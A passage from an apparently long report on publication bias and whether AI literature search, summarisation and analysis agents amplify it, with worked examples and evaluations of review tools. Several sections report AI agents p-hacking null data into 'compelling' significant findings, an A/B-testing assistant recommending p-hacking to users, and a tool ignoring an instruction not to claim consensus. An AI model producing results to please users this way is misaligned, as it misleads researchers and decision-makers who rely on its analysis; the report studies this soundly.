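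Both pipelines rely on trim-and-fill, which did especially badly in simulations with publication bias. Neither runs a selection model, PET-PEESE or RoBMA. Adding these would be fairly easy, but someone would still have to decide which result to believe.

Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026), in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, show how much the answers can differ. They used a set of antidepressant trials for which earlier researchers had recovered unpublished results. The set contains 71 published and 12 unpublished comparisons with placebo, so the effect across both can serve as a benchmark.

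| Analysis of the antidepressant trials | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, published and unpublished | 0.25 |
| Published only, no correction | 0.31 |
| Published only, PET | 0.03 |
| Published only, p-curve | 0.35 |
| Published only, Dan and colleagues' method | 0.22 |

PET lowered the effect estimate by more than four times as much as it should have, and p-curve moved it in the wrong direction. An AI agent that ran these methods with flawless code would get the same numbers, and if it chose PET, it would report that antidepressants hardly work.

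Dan and colleagues came closer by using information other than the published effects. Antidepressant trials with more severely ill control groups tend to report larger benefits. If the control groups in published trials are sicker than eligible patients in general, this suggests that trials with smaller benefits went unpublished. Their confidence interval, 0.15 to 0.30, includes the benchmark of 0.25. However, they took their reference for how ill eligible patients are from the published trials themselves, so this test doesn't show how well the method works with an independent reference. The benchmark is also a little uncertain, because a simpler way of pooling all 83 comparisons gives 0.29.

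Their method uses trial registries to estimate what share of completed trials has available results, which can't be determined from the published papers alone. A count of registered trials can help even when their results are missing. In the worked example, an analyst who didn't know the publication rates had to guess how much weight to give the published non-significant trials. With a registry count of 1,000 trials, the analyst could calculate the right weight, about five, provided that every significant trial was published and the missing trials resemble the published non-significant ones. An AI agent could count the registry entries.

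### Searching for the missing results

Suppose researchers have registered and completed 12 equally large trials of the sleeping pill. Four appeared in journals and found an average gain of 15 minutes. The other eight found an average of zero, so the true average is 5 minutes. An agent could look for the missing results as follows:

1. Search the registries for every trial of the pill, without requiring a linked publication.
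2. Look for papers on each trial using its registration number, then its title, investigators, location and sample size.
3. For trials without a paper, check for results posted in the registry, regulators' reviews, theses and preprints.
4. Compare dates, sites and participant numbers to avoid counting a trial twice.
5. Compare the outcomes in each registration with those reported.
6. Pool the available results and list the trials that still have none.

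If the agent finds results for five of the eight missing trials, and these average zero, the pooled gain falls from 15 minutes to 60 ÷ 9, or 6.7 minutes. The amplification ratio is then 1.7 ÷ 10, or 0.17. A doctor would also learn that three completed trials are still missing.

People already check by hand whether registered trials have led to published papers. For *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers first checked the registry for a linked paper. If there was none, they searched Google for the registration number, and then for the trial's title with the investigator's name.

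The later steps matter because registration numbers often fail to connect a trial with its paper. *A systematic review of the processes used to link clinical trial registrations* (Bashir, Bourgeois and Dunn, 2017) found 12 studies that started from registry entries and compared ways of finding the papers. Registration numbers led to a paper for a median of 23% of the trials, and manual work found papers for a further 17%. In one set of 677 trials, registration numbers led to 96 papers, and people found another 219 by searching or contacting investigators. A program that used only registration numbers would have counted those 219 trials as unpublished.

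*The TrialsTracker*, an older automated monitor of unreported trials, can count a published trial as unreported when the paper omits its registration number, although its overall rates of non-publication were consistent with those from manual searches. Language models might match papers to trials more reliably because they can compare descriptions of a trial as well as its number.

### What AI systems have found so far

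The best test of whether AI can establish that a trial has no public results comes from Wang and colleagues, who needed such trials for their forecasting questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 searched the web for each trial. Other software ran three reworded queries through the Brave search engine and looked up the trial's registration number in PubMed and on preprint servers. GPT-5 then checked whether each document from these additional searches concerned the right trial and whether it reported a result.

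The manual check of 50 trials, which found only the blurry conference poster, took a researcher up to four hours and more than 200 web pages per trial. Wang and colleagues also searched Embase, a subscription database, for all the trials that passed, and found no earlier results. But these were mostly recent trials, and all had results that appeared online later. Results would be harder to find for a 1990s trial whose only report is a printed thesis. The manual check also covered only trials that the system had passed, so it doesn't show how often the system wrongly reported finding a result.

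Starting with a registry can also uncover trials that reviewers missed. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, repeated a review of 29 trials of drugs for advanced colorectal cancer. Some of their agents screened 1,784 records from ClinicalTrials.gov, and others searched the web. With human help, the system found all 22 of the original trials that were in the registry and 17 further eligible ones. The other seven original trials were not in ClinicalTrials.gov; six predated 2007, and one took place in Japan.

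Ren and colleagues list a published report for 12 of the 17 extra trials, so most were available studies that the original reviewers had missed or excluded, rather than recovered unpublished results. People also made many of the important decisions. The agents agreed to include only 14 trials and disagreed about 100, of which two human reviewers accepted 24. Three of the paper's authors work for HopeAI, a company whose model appears in some of the tests.

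AI seems more reliable at finding missing outcomes within a trial. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini to compare the original registrations of 150 trials with the versions that contained results. Human reviewers found that the later versions omitted 203 of the 1,032 planned outcomes and added 431 others. The models identified 195 of the omissions and 422 of the additions, at an estimated cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

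This could help flag articles that omit a trial's original main result, as some of the antidepressant articles did, though it can't recover the missing values. Ying and colleagues also compared two versions of the same registry entry, which should be easier than comparing an entry with a journal article.

*ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) describes a platform that combines registry records with information that language models extract from PubMed articles. Its evaluation covers 21 details of how trials were planned, and the developers list extracting results as future work.

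No published study seems to have asked an AI system to recover unpublished results and then measured how much closer they bring the pooled estimate to the truth. The FDA's antidepressant files could be used to check the system's answers, but those results may already be in its training data. A better test would use a less famous group of drugs for which researchers have obtained the regulator's files. It should measure how many unpublished trials the system found, how many results it recovered and how often it counted a trial twice.

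Most fields outside medicine have no comparable set of regulators' files, and many of their null results have no report for an agent to find. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results in the TESS archive. An AI system could help with those only if the researchers had deposited their data, and it would have to analyse the data itself.

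## Whether the distortion compounds across stages and over time

An AI tool can add bias when it searches, when it summarises, and when another model judges the summary. If these biases multiply, three small ones could produce a large distortion. *Dead Science Walking*, a position paper by Kargi Chauhan of the University of California, Santa Cruz, tries to estimate the total for "AI scientists", systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and write and review papers. It estimates that a typical system could multiply the distortion by 2.18.

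### The null result gap

Chauhan starts with a measure of how far a literature overstates its own success:

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate.

In psychology, papers present about 92% of hypotheses as successful, but a large project in 2015 replicated only about 36% of 100 studies, a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. The drug-discovery figure relies heavily on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, so these two estimates cover nearly the same field, and the difference between them shows how rough the numbers are. Chauhan also states that 11 of the 53 studies held up, when the true number was six, or 11%. Chauhan calls all three gaps order-of-magnitude estimates and says the fields may not represent science as a whole.

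The calculation also treats a failed replication as proof that the claim was false. A replication can miss a real effect, especially if the original paper exaggerated it and the new team chose too small a sample as a result. If replications detect 60% of real effects, for example, and wrongly confirm 2.5% of false claims, then a success rate of 36% means about 58% of the claims are true. The gap in psychology would then be 0.34 instead of 0.56.

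### Three multiplied factors

Chauhan then assigns a factor to each of the three stages of an AI scientist's work and multiplies the factors to get an "amplification index". Chauhan also tries two sets of lower factors.

| Setting | Retrieval | Generation | Evaluation | Product | Product × 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.18 | 1.22 |
| Lower | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.1 | 1.52 | 0.85 |
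| Lowest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

The last two columns differ because the paper defines the index as the product of the factors alone, but later multiplies that product by the gap and uses the same symbol for the result. The 1.22 can't be a gap, since a difference between two shares never exceeds 1. Chauhan interprets it as a sign that the system has reached a "saturated regime", with little pressure left to represent failures. But saturation is a reason not to multiply, because a gap that starts at 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most 1.79 (1 ÷ 0.56), and reaching that limit would require presenting every claim as successful when none was true.

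Nobody measured the three factors in a working system. The retrieval factor draws partly on the 40-point publication gap in the TESS archive. The null result gap already includes the effect of such missing studies, so the index counts that effect twice. The generation factor comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's work on overgeneralisation, which can exaggerate null results as well as positive ones. The evaluation factor comes from research on models as judges, which found that GPT-4 often preferred whichever answer came first. That would help a positive paper only if it came first.

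*LLM-REVal* (2025) provides some more direct evidence on evaluation. It simulated several rounds of AI research and AI review, and found that the AI reviewers overrated AI-written papers and undervalued critical work by people. This could help AI-written papers get into the literature, but a preference for their style is different from a preference for positive results.

Multiplying the factors is also valid only if each stage has the same effect regardless of what happened earlier. In the worked example, where the true effect is 0.20 and the published average is 0.32, a search that favours significant trials has an amplification ratio of about 1.3, and a summary that mentions only the significant trials has a ratio of 2.5. The product is about 3.3, but the combined ratio is only 2.5, because the summary reports 0.50 whether or not the search has already dropped some of the null results.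 Chauhan instead expects positive search results to make the writing and reviewing more positive as well. That could also happen, for instance if a model mentions null results only when the search returns several of them.

Stages can also correct one another, but the index can't reflect this because it requires every factor to be at least 1. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents drafted five papers and a reviewer built into the process re-ran each analysis. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. Another abstract didn't mention that control tests with scrambled data had produced changes as large as the main result. After the review, the agent rewrote that paper to say that the study had not established the effect. This is a small sample, and nobody reviewed the final versions. If a reviewer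 halved the distortion, the factor for that stage would be 0.5, and the baseline index would fall to 1.4 × 1.3 × 0.5, or 0.91.

Chauhan describes the factors as "first-order estimates" and is confident only in the qualitative claim that systems without access to null results and retractions are more likely to amplify the positive slant than to correct it. The paper proposes testing retrieval, generation and evaluation on collections of studies with known shares of null results.

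Measuring compounding would require testing the stages together. Researchers could invent a set of trials with a known true effect, write them all up, and hide some according to a publication rule. They could then run the pipeline eight times, once for each combination of AI systems and faithful substitutes across the three stages. A substitute could be the complete set of published papers or an ordinary meta-analysis. Comparing the amplification ratios would show whether the errors multiply, overlap or cancel out. Because the trials are invented, their results would not be in the models' training data.

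### AI-assisted papers and reviews

The index covers a single pass through the pipeline. Over time, AI-written papers can enter the literature and become evidence for later models. Chauhan warns of "replication laundering", in which one AI system makes a claim, another cites it, and the claim then reappears as if someone had confirmed it independently.

In some fields, most new papers already contain AI-assisted writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports an excess of AI-associated vocabulary in 89% of open-access biomedical papers by the end of 2025. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share of AI-assisted astronomy papers at 87% in the first half of 2026. These figures include papers in which a model only polished the text. Almost all the astronomers who declared their use of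 AI said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, which shouldn't change a paper's results.

Papers written entirely by AI are much rarer. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) examines 912 of them from an economics project at the University of Zurich. In head-to-head comparisons, human-written papers beat them 82.9% of the time.

Science as a whole may have changed less than these numbers suggest. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from five disciplines and found that most trends from before 2023 had continued. Their data end in 2025, so they cover at most a year of widespread use of coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own.

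AI also writes some peer reviews. Lee cites an estimate that 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-detection tools. Submissions grew from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026.

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, have started to limit submissions. arXiv received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and Gault (2026) reported that its moderators were struggling to keep up. In October it introduced a limit of two submissions a month per person, but submissions still rose to 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A year earlier, arXiv had announced that it would require peer review for review articles and position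 papers before posting. That rule is more relevant to the feedback loop than the monthly limit, because a model can write a review from existing papers without new data.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the submission cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. The cap could also worsen publication bias. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, so a researcher with three finished papers has a reason to hold back the one with a null result.

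Journals' rules seem to have had little effect on AI-assisted writing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) cites He and Bu (2026), who conclude that these policies "fail to curb the surge".

### Agents that search for significant results

AI-assisted analysis matters more for publication bias than AI-assisted writing, because an agent that does analysis can affect the result itself. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 surveyed social scientists had adopted coding agents by early 2026. Adopters posted more working papers than non-adopters, though this may be because productive researchers adopt the tools sooner.

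Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich tested whether such agents p-hack in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026). They simulated trials of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They let the agents explore the data freely and asked them for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. An analyst who chose a single test in advance would get a significant result 5% of the time.

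| Model | Datasets with a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the 18 outcomes were unrelated, testing all of them would produce at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60). GPT-6-Luna must have searched further, perhaps by changing the sample or the regression. It did almost as badly on 102 datasets drawn from three published economics studies and given a fake or reshuffled treatment, reporting a significant result for 97% of them.

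The request for something compelling invited this behaviour, and a person given the same instructions might also have looked for a significant result. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) also found that agents sometimes made a simpler mistake. They misread high p-values as strong evidence and so saw effects in meaningless data.

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction, which works because an agent is a program that researchers can run again. They rerun it on random subsets of the data and check how often it picks the same analysis. If it does so in a share *a* of the subsets where that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and a share *b* of the others, then

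corrected p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

In one test with real survey data, GPT-6-Luna reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.012). It picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others, so the correction raised the p-value to 0.030. In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5%, but it takes hundreds of reruns and misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test of employment chosen in advance.

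The agents' behaviour also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported significant results in 74% of the trials with no effect. But when it was given data from a famous study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding, it declined, saying that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

Findings about particular models can go out of date quickly. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold either pro- or anti-immigration views, then gave them all the same survey data. The two groups tended to reach opposing conclusions. Gunsilius and colleagues got the same split with that model, but it disappeared with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Both newer models still reported effects that didn't exist when they were asked for a compelling finding.

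Reviewers will struggle to detect this kind of selection, because each analysis can be reasonable on its own. Miao and colleagues collected reports on four research questions, and 86% of them passed an AI review for major errors. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher can afford to run dozens and report one.

AI agents have also encouraged p-hacking in commercial use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. In some sessions, it recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days, to users who wanted a positive result. The developers now audit completed sessions for such recommendations.

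### When models learn from AI-written papers

A small calculation shows when this feedback would make publication bias worse. As in the worked example, let new human studies overstate an effect by 0.12. AI-written papers make up a share *s* of the record and repeat the previous record's error multiplied by *r*. The error in the next round is then

new error = (1 − s) × 0.12 + s × r × old error.

If *r* is 1, the error stays at 0.12 however many AI-written papers there are. If *r* is 1.3, the error settles at about 0.14 when AI-written papers make up 30% of the record (*s* = 0.3), and at 0.40 when they make up 70%. If *s* × *r* reaches 1, the error keeps growing. Nobody seems to have measured *s* or *r* for a real field, and a careful reviewer wouldn't count an AI summary as a new study. But even accurate repetition can mislead a reader who mistakes five papers based on one trial for five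 separate trials.

The best-known warning about such loops is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. The later models lost the rarer parts of the original data, a process known as model collapse. Chauhan suggests that null results and failed replications could disappear from the scientific record in a similar way.

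Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text usually adds to the old text instead of replacing it, and that models trained on the growing collection did not collapse. A simple example, estimating an average, shows why. If each generation learns only from samples produced by the last one, every round adds the same error variance, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If each generation learns from all the samples so far, the second round adds only 1/4 as much variance as the first, the third adds 1/9, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's variance.

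Keeping the original papers helps less against publication bias, because they are already biased. Doing so can stop AI-written papers from taking over the record, but it can't bring the record's average closer to the truth. That would require adding the missing null results.

### Whether AI could make null results worth publishing

AI could help to supply those null results by making reports of them faster to search and write. Lee argues that leaving failures in the file drawer made sense when finding someone else's failed experiment took more effort than repeating it. A model can search a huge number of failure reports in seconds, so each report becomes more useful. A quick AI draft might have helped the TESS researchers who had merely given their null results lower priority. But more of them had given up because they thought the results were unpublishable, a problem that faster writing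 doesn't solve.

Fast analysis also tempts researchers to keep looking for a significant result, since an agent can search the same data for one in about the time it takes to draft the null result. Lee accepts that the pressure to produce positive results will remain unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for failures. Publishing many careless reports of failures could also be worse than leaving failures unreported, as happens now. Lee therefore suggests sorting the reports into flawed studies, sound studies that found no effect, and unclear cases. Chauhan proposes databases in which AI systems could look up each null result's hypothesis, methods, effect size and confidence interval.

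AI can also reduce the work of checking published results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code correctly completed 93.4% of tasks that involved reproducing results from 54 papers, while OpenAI's Codex completed 62.1%. Reproducing a number confirms the calculation but doesn't show how many other analyses the researchers tried. To test whether a result depends on the analysis chosen, an agent can rerun the study with many reasonable variations, as in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026). Those agents' work still needs checking, because 108 serious problems remained across 69 papers after the final audit, including 14 that could change the estimates.

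Registered reports directly address the pressure for positive results, and researchers could apply the format to AI agents by including the model, prompt and analysis code in the plan. Gunsilius and colleagues note that fully specifying an analysis in advance would prevent an agent from choosing one based on its result, but would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a related scheme for studies that use language models to generate or label data, where researchers can keep adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want. They would instead register their analysis for the next model, before they can tune their prompts on it. This would make p-hacking harder, but unlike a registered report, it wouldn't guarantee that a journal publishes a null result.

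## How far AI summaries of research can be relied on for decisions

Suppose a government is considering the treatment from the worked example as a national programme. It costs $1,000 per person, and officials value an improvement of one standard deviation at $4,000, so the programme pays for itself only if the effect exceeds 0.25. The published trials average 0.32, and a correction that removes half of the publication bias gives 0.26. The officials would fund the programme based on either figure. But the true effect is 0.20, so they would lose $200 per participant.

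The harm a biased summary does depends on the threshold. The last column below uses the earlier example of an AI search that misses null results more often than positive ones.

| Programme pays if the effect exceeds | Truth (0.20) | Half-corrected (0.26) | Faithful pooling (0.32) | Biased AI search (0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Fund | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| 0.25 | Don't fund | Fund | Fund | Fund |
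| 0.35 | Don't fund | Don't fund | Don't fund | Fund |

With a threshold of 0.15, every summary leads to the right decision. With 0.35, faithful pooling leads to the right decision and the AI search leads to the wrong one, so amplification costs money. With 0.25, even an accurate summary of the published trials leads to the wrong decision, and amplifying the bias makes no further difference. That decision would be right only if the summary's amplification ratio were below (0.25 − 0.20) ÷ 0.12, or 0.42, which means removing at least 58% of the publication bias.

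### What human reviewers miss

The alternative to an AI summary is often a human review with its own errors, or no review at all. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, though most of these errors are minor. Human reviews also take so long that some of their evidence is out of date by the time they are published. Most human meta-analyses in healthcare include no formal test for publication bias.

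People also miss relevant studies. Flemyng et al. (2025), writing for four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews, give an estimate of 13% for the risk that one person screening abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study. They suggest that AI could reduce this risk as a second screener. If a model also missed 13%, its errors were unrelated to the person's, and the team kept every study that either selected, the team would lose only 1.7% of relevant studies (0.13 × 0.13). In practice the errors would probably overlap, because an abstract that leaves out a disappointing outcome can mislead both.

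AI doesn't have to be perfect to improve on current practice. But most comparisons measure how well AI reproduces a human review, and in the example a perfect reproduction gives 0.32.

### AI reviews compared with human ones

The most impressive figures come from otto-SR, a system that uses language models for the whole review process, from search to analysis. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared it with the usual procedure, in which two people do each task.

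| Measure | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles kept (sensitivity) | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant articles rejected (specificity) | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of data extraction | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Cao's team also used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, which they estimate would take about 12 years of work by traditional methods. The system ran on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, according to the UBC Wiki, so newer models might do better. Otto-SR has not been released publicly, which makes it hard for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

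Even if the figures hold in every setting, they provide little information about publication bias. Screening and extraction start from records returned by a search, so an unreported trial can't affect the score of either the software or the human reviewers. The same limitation applies to MedEvidence, which scores models against Cochrane's conclusions.

Cochrane is running its own test of AI tools, called CESAR. The protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), describes a comparison between AI tools and two trained researchers working independently without AI. The test covers title and abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in about 15 real updates of Cochrane reviews. The team can drop weak tools or add new ones during the study. Cochrane chose the first two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions.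 It expected results in the latter part of 2026, but none seem to be out yet.

Reviewers had never agreed on what counts as "good enough", so the protocol had to define it. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng lists the rules for when the team will stop using a tool. For screening, the team will stop if sensitivity is below 80% or the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the team will stop if sensitivity is below 92% or major errors exceed 3%.

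An overall sensitivity figure can hide a bias, though. In the worked example, a tool with 80% sensitivity would miss 67 of the 335 published trials. If all 67 were non-significant, the pooled estimate would rise from 0.32 to

(169 × 0.50 + 99 × 0.14) ÷ 268 = 0.37.

Reporting sensitivity separately for significant and non-significant trials would expose this. The CESAR team might detect it another way, because they also plan to measure how errors change a review's findings. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*, says nobody has quantified that before. The comparison could therefore show that AI makes a review more biased than the human version, but not how biased the human version is, unless the human reviewers happen to find the missing trials.

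*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* tested AI synthesis on a non-medical subject, using a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The human reviewers had found 102 articles that mention the pattern, 18 of which discuss it in substance. In summer 2026, researchers gave all 102 to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM, and asked for a critical synthesis. Two experts then scored the results without knowing which tool had written each one.

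The experts found the syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. All three tools overstated the level of agreement in the literature. NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. In a separate task, the tools classified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussions. Anyone who counted papers from that output would greatly overestimate the amount of research on the subject.

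One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. Several of the 102 articles do the same, but the scientists who first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had inherited the error from the literature, so a check against those articles would have missed it. The experts caught it because they knew the original definition. This design is therefore better at revealing shared errors than one that only counts matches with a human review, though one of the two experts had led the human review and so might miss the same errors. The test also involved no effect sizes, and each tool ran only once, so an amplification ratio can't be calculated from the results.

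Policymakers sometimes want background as well as evidence on effects. Reviews for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality answer "contextual questions", such as how a disease progresses without treatment. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Bard, Claude or Perplexity 25 of these questions, using versions from about 2023. Two raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for structure but only 2.86 for how well they matched the human answers. They found few factual errors, but three citations in one answer could not be traced, and the answers rarely acknowledged uncertainty.

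The raters saw no sign of bias, but they were looking for answers skewed towards particular patients or treatments, not for publication bias. Two of their notes are more relevant. On oral health programmes for children, one rater wrote that the AI answer "assumes effectiveness". On care for adult survivors of childhood cancer, the human review included a warning that some resources had limited reach and effectiveness, and the raters noted that the AI answer differed.

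In both cases the human answer was more cautious, and comparing it with the AI answer revealed the problem. If the human reviewers had made the same assumption, the AI answers would have scored higher. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what an official would get today.

### How good the research on AI review tools is

Researchers who test AI tools have the same reasons as other scientists to publish successes. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, searched the literature up to December 2025 and examined 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.52 for completeness of reporting, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for protocol information.

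The worst gap in reporting was whether studies kept development separate from testing. A researcher who adjusts a prompt after seeing the test results can make a model look better than it is. The usual safeguard is to lock away the test data before tuning the prompt, but the studies did not report doing this for 439 of the 440 tasks (99.8%). Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, illustrate the problem with two medical students. Ren scored 68% in an exam without seeing it beforehand, while Kai scored 95% after seeing a leaked copy of the exam, so Kai's score is poor evidence of how well Kai would treat patients.

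Testing several prompts on the same articles and reporting the best result can inflate a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 articles, every prompt has a true accuracy of 85%, and their errors are independent. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, so the developer would report about 92%. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but it comes from the same kind of selection that makes published trials look too good.

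Favourable results may be over-represented in this literature as well. The studies claimed that the model outperformed a comparator in 64.8% of tasks and that it was ready for practical use in 47.5%, though nearly always with qualifications. Those shares don't prove a bias, because the models may well have been better. Unfavourable results do get published. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 review by Lieberum and colleagues, in which 54% of 37 studies described language models as promising for systematic reviews, 24% were neutral and 22% were negative. These results are much more mixed than those in most of the fields Fanelli surveyed.

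Developers often evaluate their own AI tools, and they have little reason to publish tests that their products fail. For example, the search-performance figures for Undermind, an AI search tool, come from a benchmark its vendor wrote, according to the AI Search Evidence Wiki. Cochrane raised the problem of developers evaluating their own tools when it launched CESAR, the trade newsletter Knowledgespeak reported.

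Nobody seems to have counted the unpublished evaluations, and counting them would be hard with so few protocols. A more practical test would compare developers' results with independent ones on the same tool and task. Until someone does that, readers should expect a model to perform somewhat worse in use than in its published tests, though newer models may be better than any of those tested.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

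Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued the 2025 position statement. Authors who publish reviews with them may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the content, and a person must oversee the AI's work. They must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies or how certain the evidence is. The declaration includes the tool's version, its purpose, the reasons for trusting it, its limitations and any financial interest they have in it. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar.

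The detailed guidance is called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, describes how it grew from a single paper in September 2024 to a set of three, which have since been revised and submitted to a journal. The third paper covers choosing and using tools, and its 2026 version sorts uses of AI by how much checking they need.

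| Use of a language model or AI agent | Requirement in RAISE |
|---|---|
| Exploring a literature with Elicit, Undermind or Asta | Acceptable, but not as part of the formal search |
| Drafting text, formulating questions, translating search queries | A person checks the output |
| Screening, data extraction, quality assessment | The team tests the tool within its own review |

The overall advice for all tools based on language models is to "proceed with mitigations". Flemyng also lists reasons to reject a tool, including a lack of published tests in a relevant setting and performance claims that come only from its developers. She told The New Republic in *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* that "we don't have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out" of any of these tools.

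These rules are sensible, and testing a tool within the review could show whether it wrongly rejects null results. But they are mainly designed to stop AI from making a review worse. The checklist that Flemyng and Lenkewitz present covers biases in a tool's training and test data, with language, geography, date range and methods as examples, but it has no question about publication bias. Reviewers have to deal with that under their ordinary standards, whether or not they use AI. The rules also don't apply to an official who asks a chatbot for a summary.

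### Checks for different stakes

Someone using an AI summary should first work out how large an effect would justify the decision. Past errors give a rough idea of how far the published effect should exceed that threshold. Journals overstated the benefit of the older antidepressants by about a third, and the meta-analyses that Kvarven and colleagues checked reported effects almost three times as large, on average, as those in large replications. If the threshold is 0.25, a published effect below about 0.33, such as the programme's 0.32, could mean the true effect is too small even in a field with fairly mild bias. A published effect above 0.75 would usually be large enough.

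For a cheap and reversible choice, such as trying a free study technique, a few minutes of questioning are enough:

- Ask what effect the treatment has, without suggesting an answer.
- Ask for the pooled effect and its confidence interval, not a count of papers for and against.
- Ask what the largest trial and any preregistered replication found.
- Tell the model to compare each abstract's conclusion with its main result before judging the treatment.
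- Ask which registered trials have no published results, and whether the tool actually searched a registry.

If an AI tool can't give an effect size, its summary may still be useful for finding papers, but it can't show whether the effect is large enough to justify the decision.

Before spending a large sum, an organisation should look beyond the papers the tool found. Access is the easiest problem to fix. In the Spanish plume test, logging in to a university library raised the number of articles found from 42 to 82 for Codex and from 15 to 79 for Claude Code. Some of the articles they had missed were free to read, but on sites that blocked automated requests. A library login won't reveal results that no journal published, so the organisation should also search trial registries, regulators' files, theses and preprints.

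Someone should then check what the tool rejected. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of heart scans, shows how to organise this. After AI models had screened 1,415 records, a separate Claude Opus 5.5 session re-screened the 1,280 they had not selected and flagged 125. Another session, which couldn't see the first one's decisions, assessed those 125 and a random 50 of the remaining 1,155. Even if a sample that small contained no mistakes, the true error rate among the 1,155 could be almost 6%, or about 67 missed records. The same model may also repeat its mistakes, so a person should read at least part of the sample.

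The next step is to ask how much publication bias it would take to reverse the decision. This is easier to answer than how large the bias is. In the worked example, if each published non-significant trial gets a weight of w, the corrected effect is

(169 × 0.50 + w × 166 × 0.14) ÷ (169 + w × 166).

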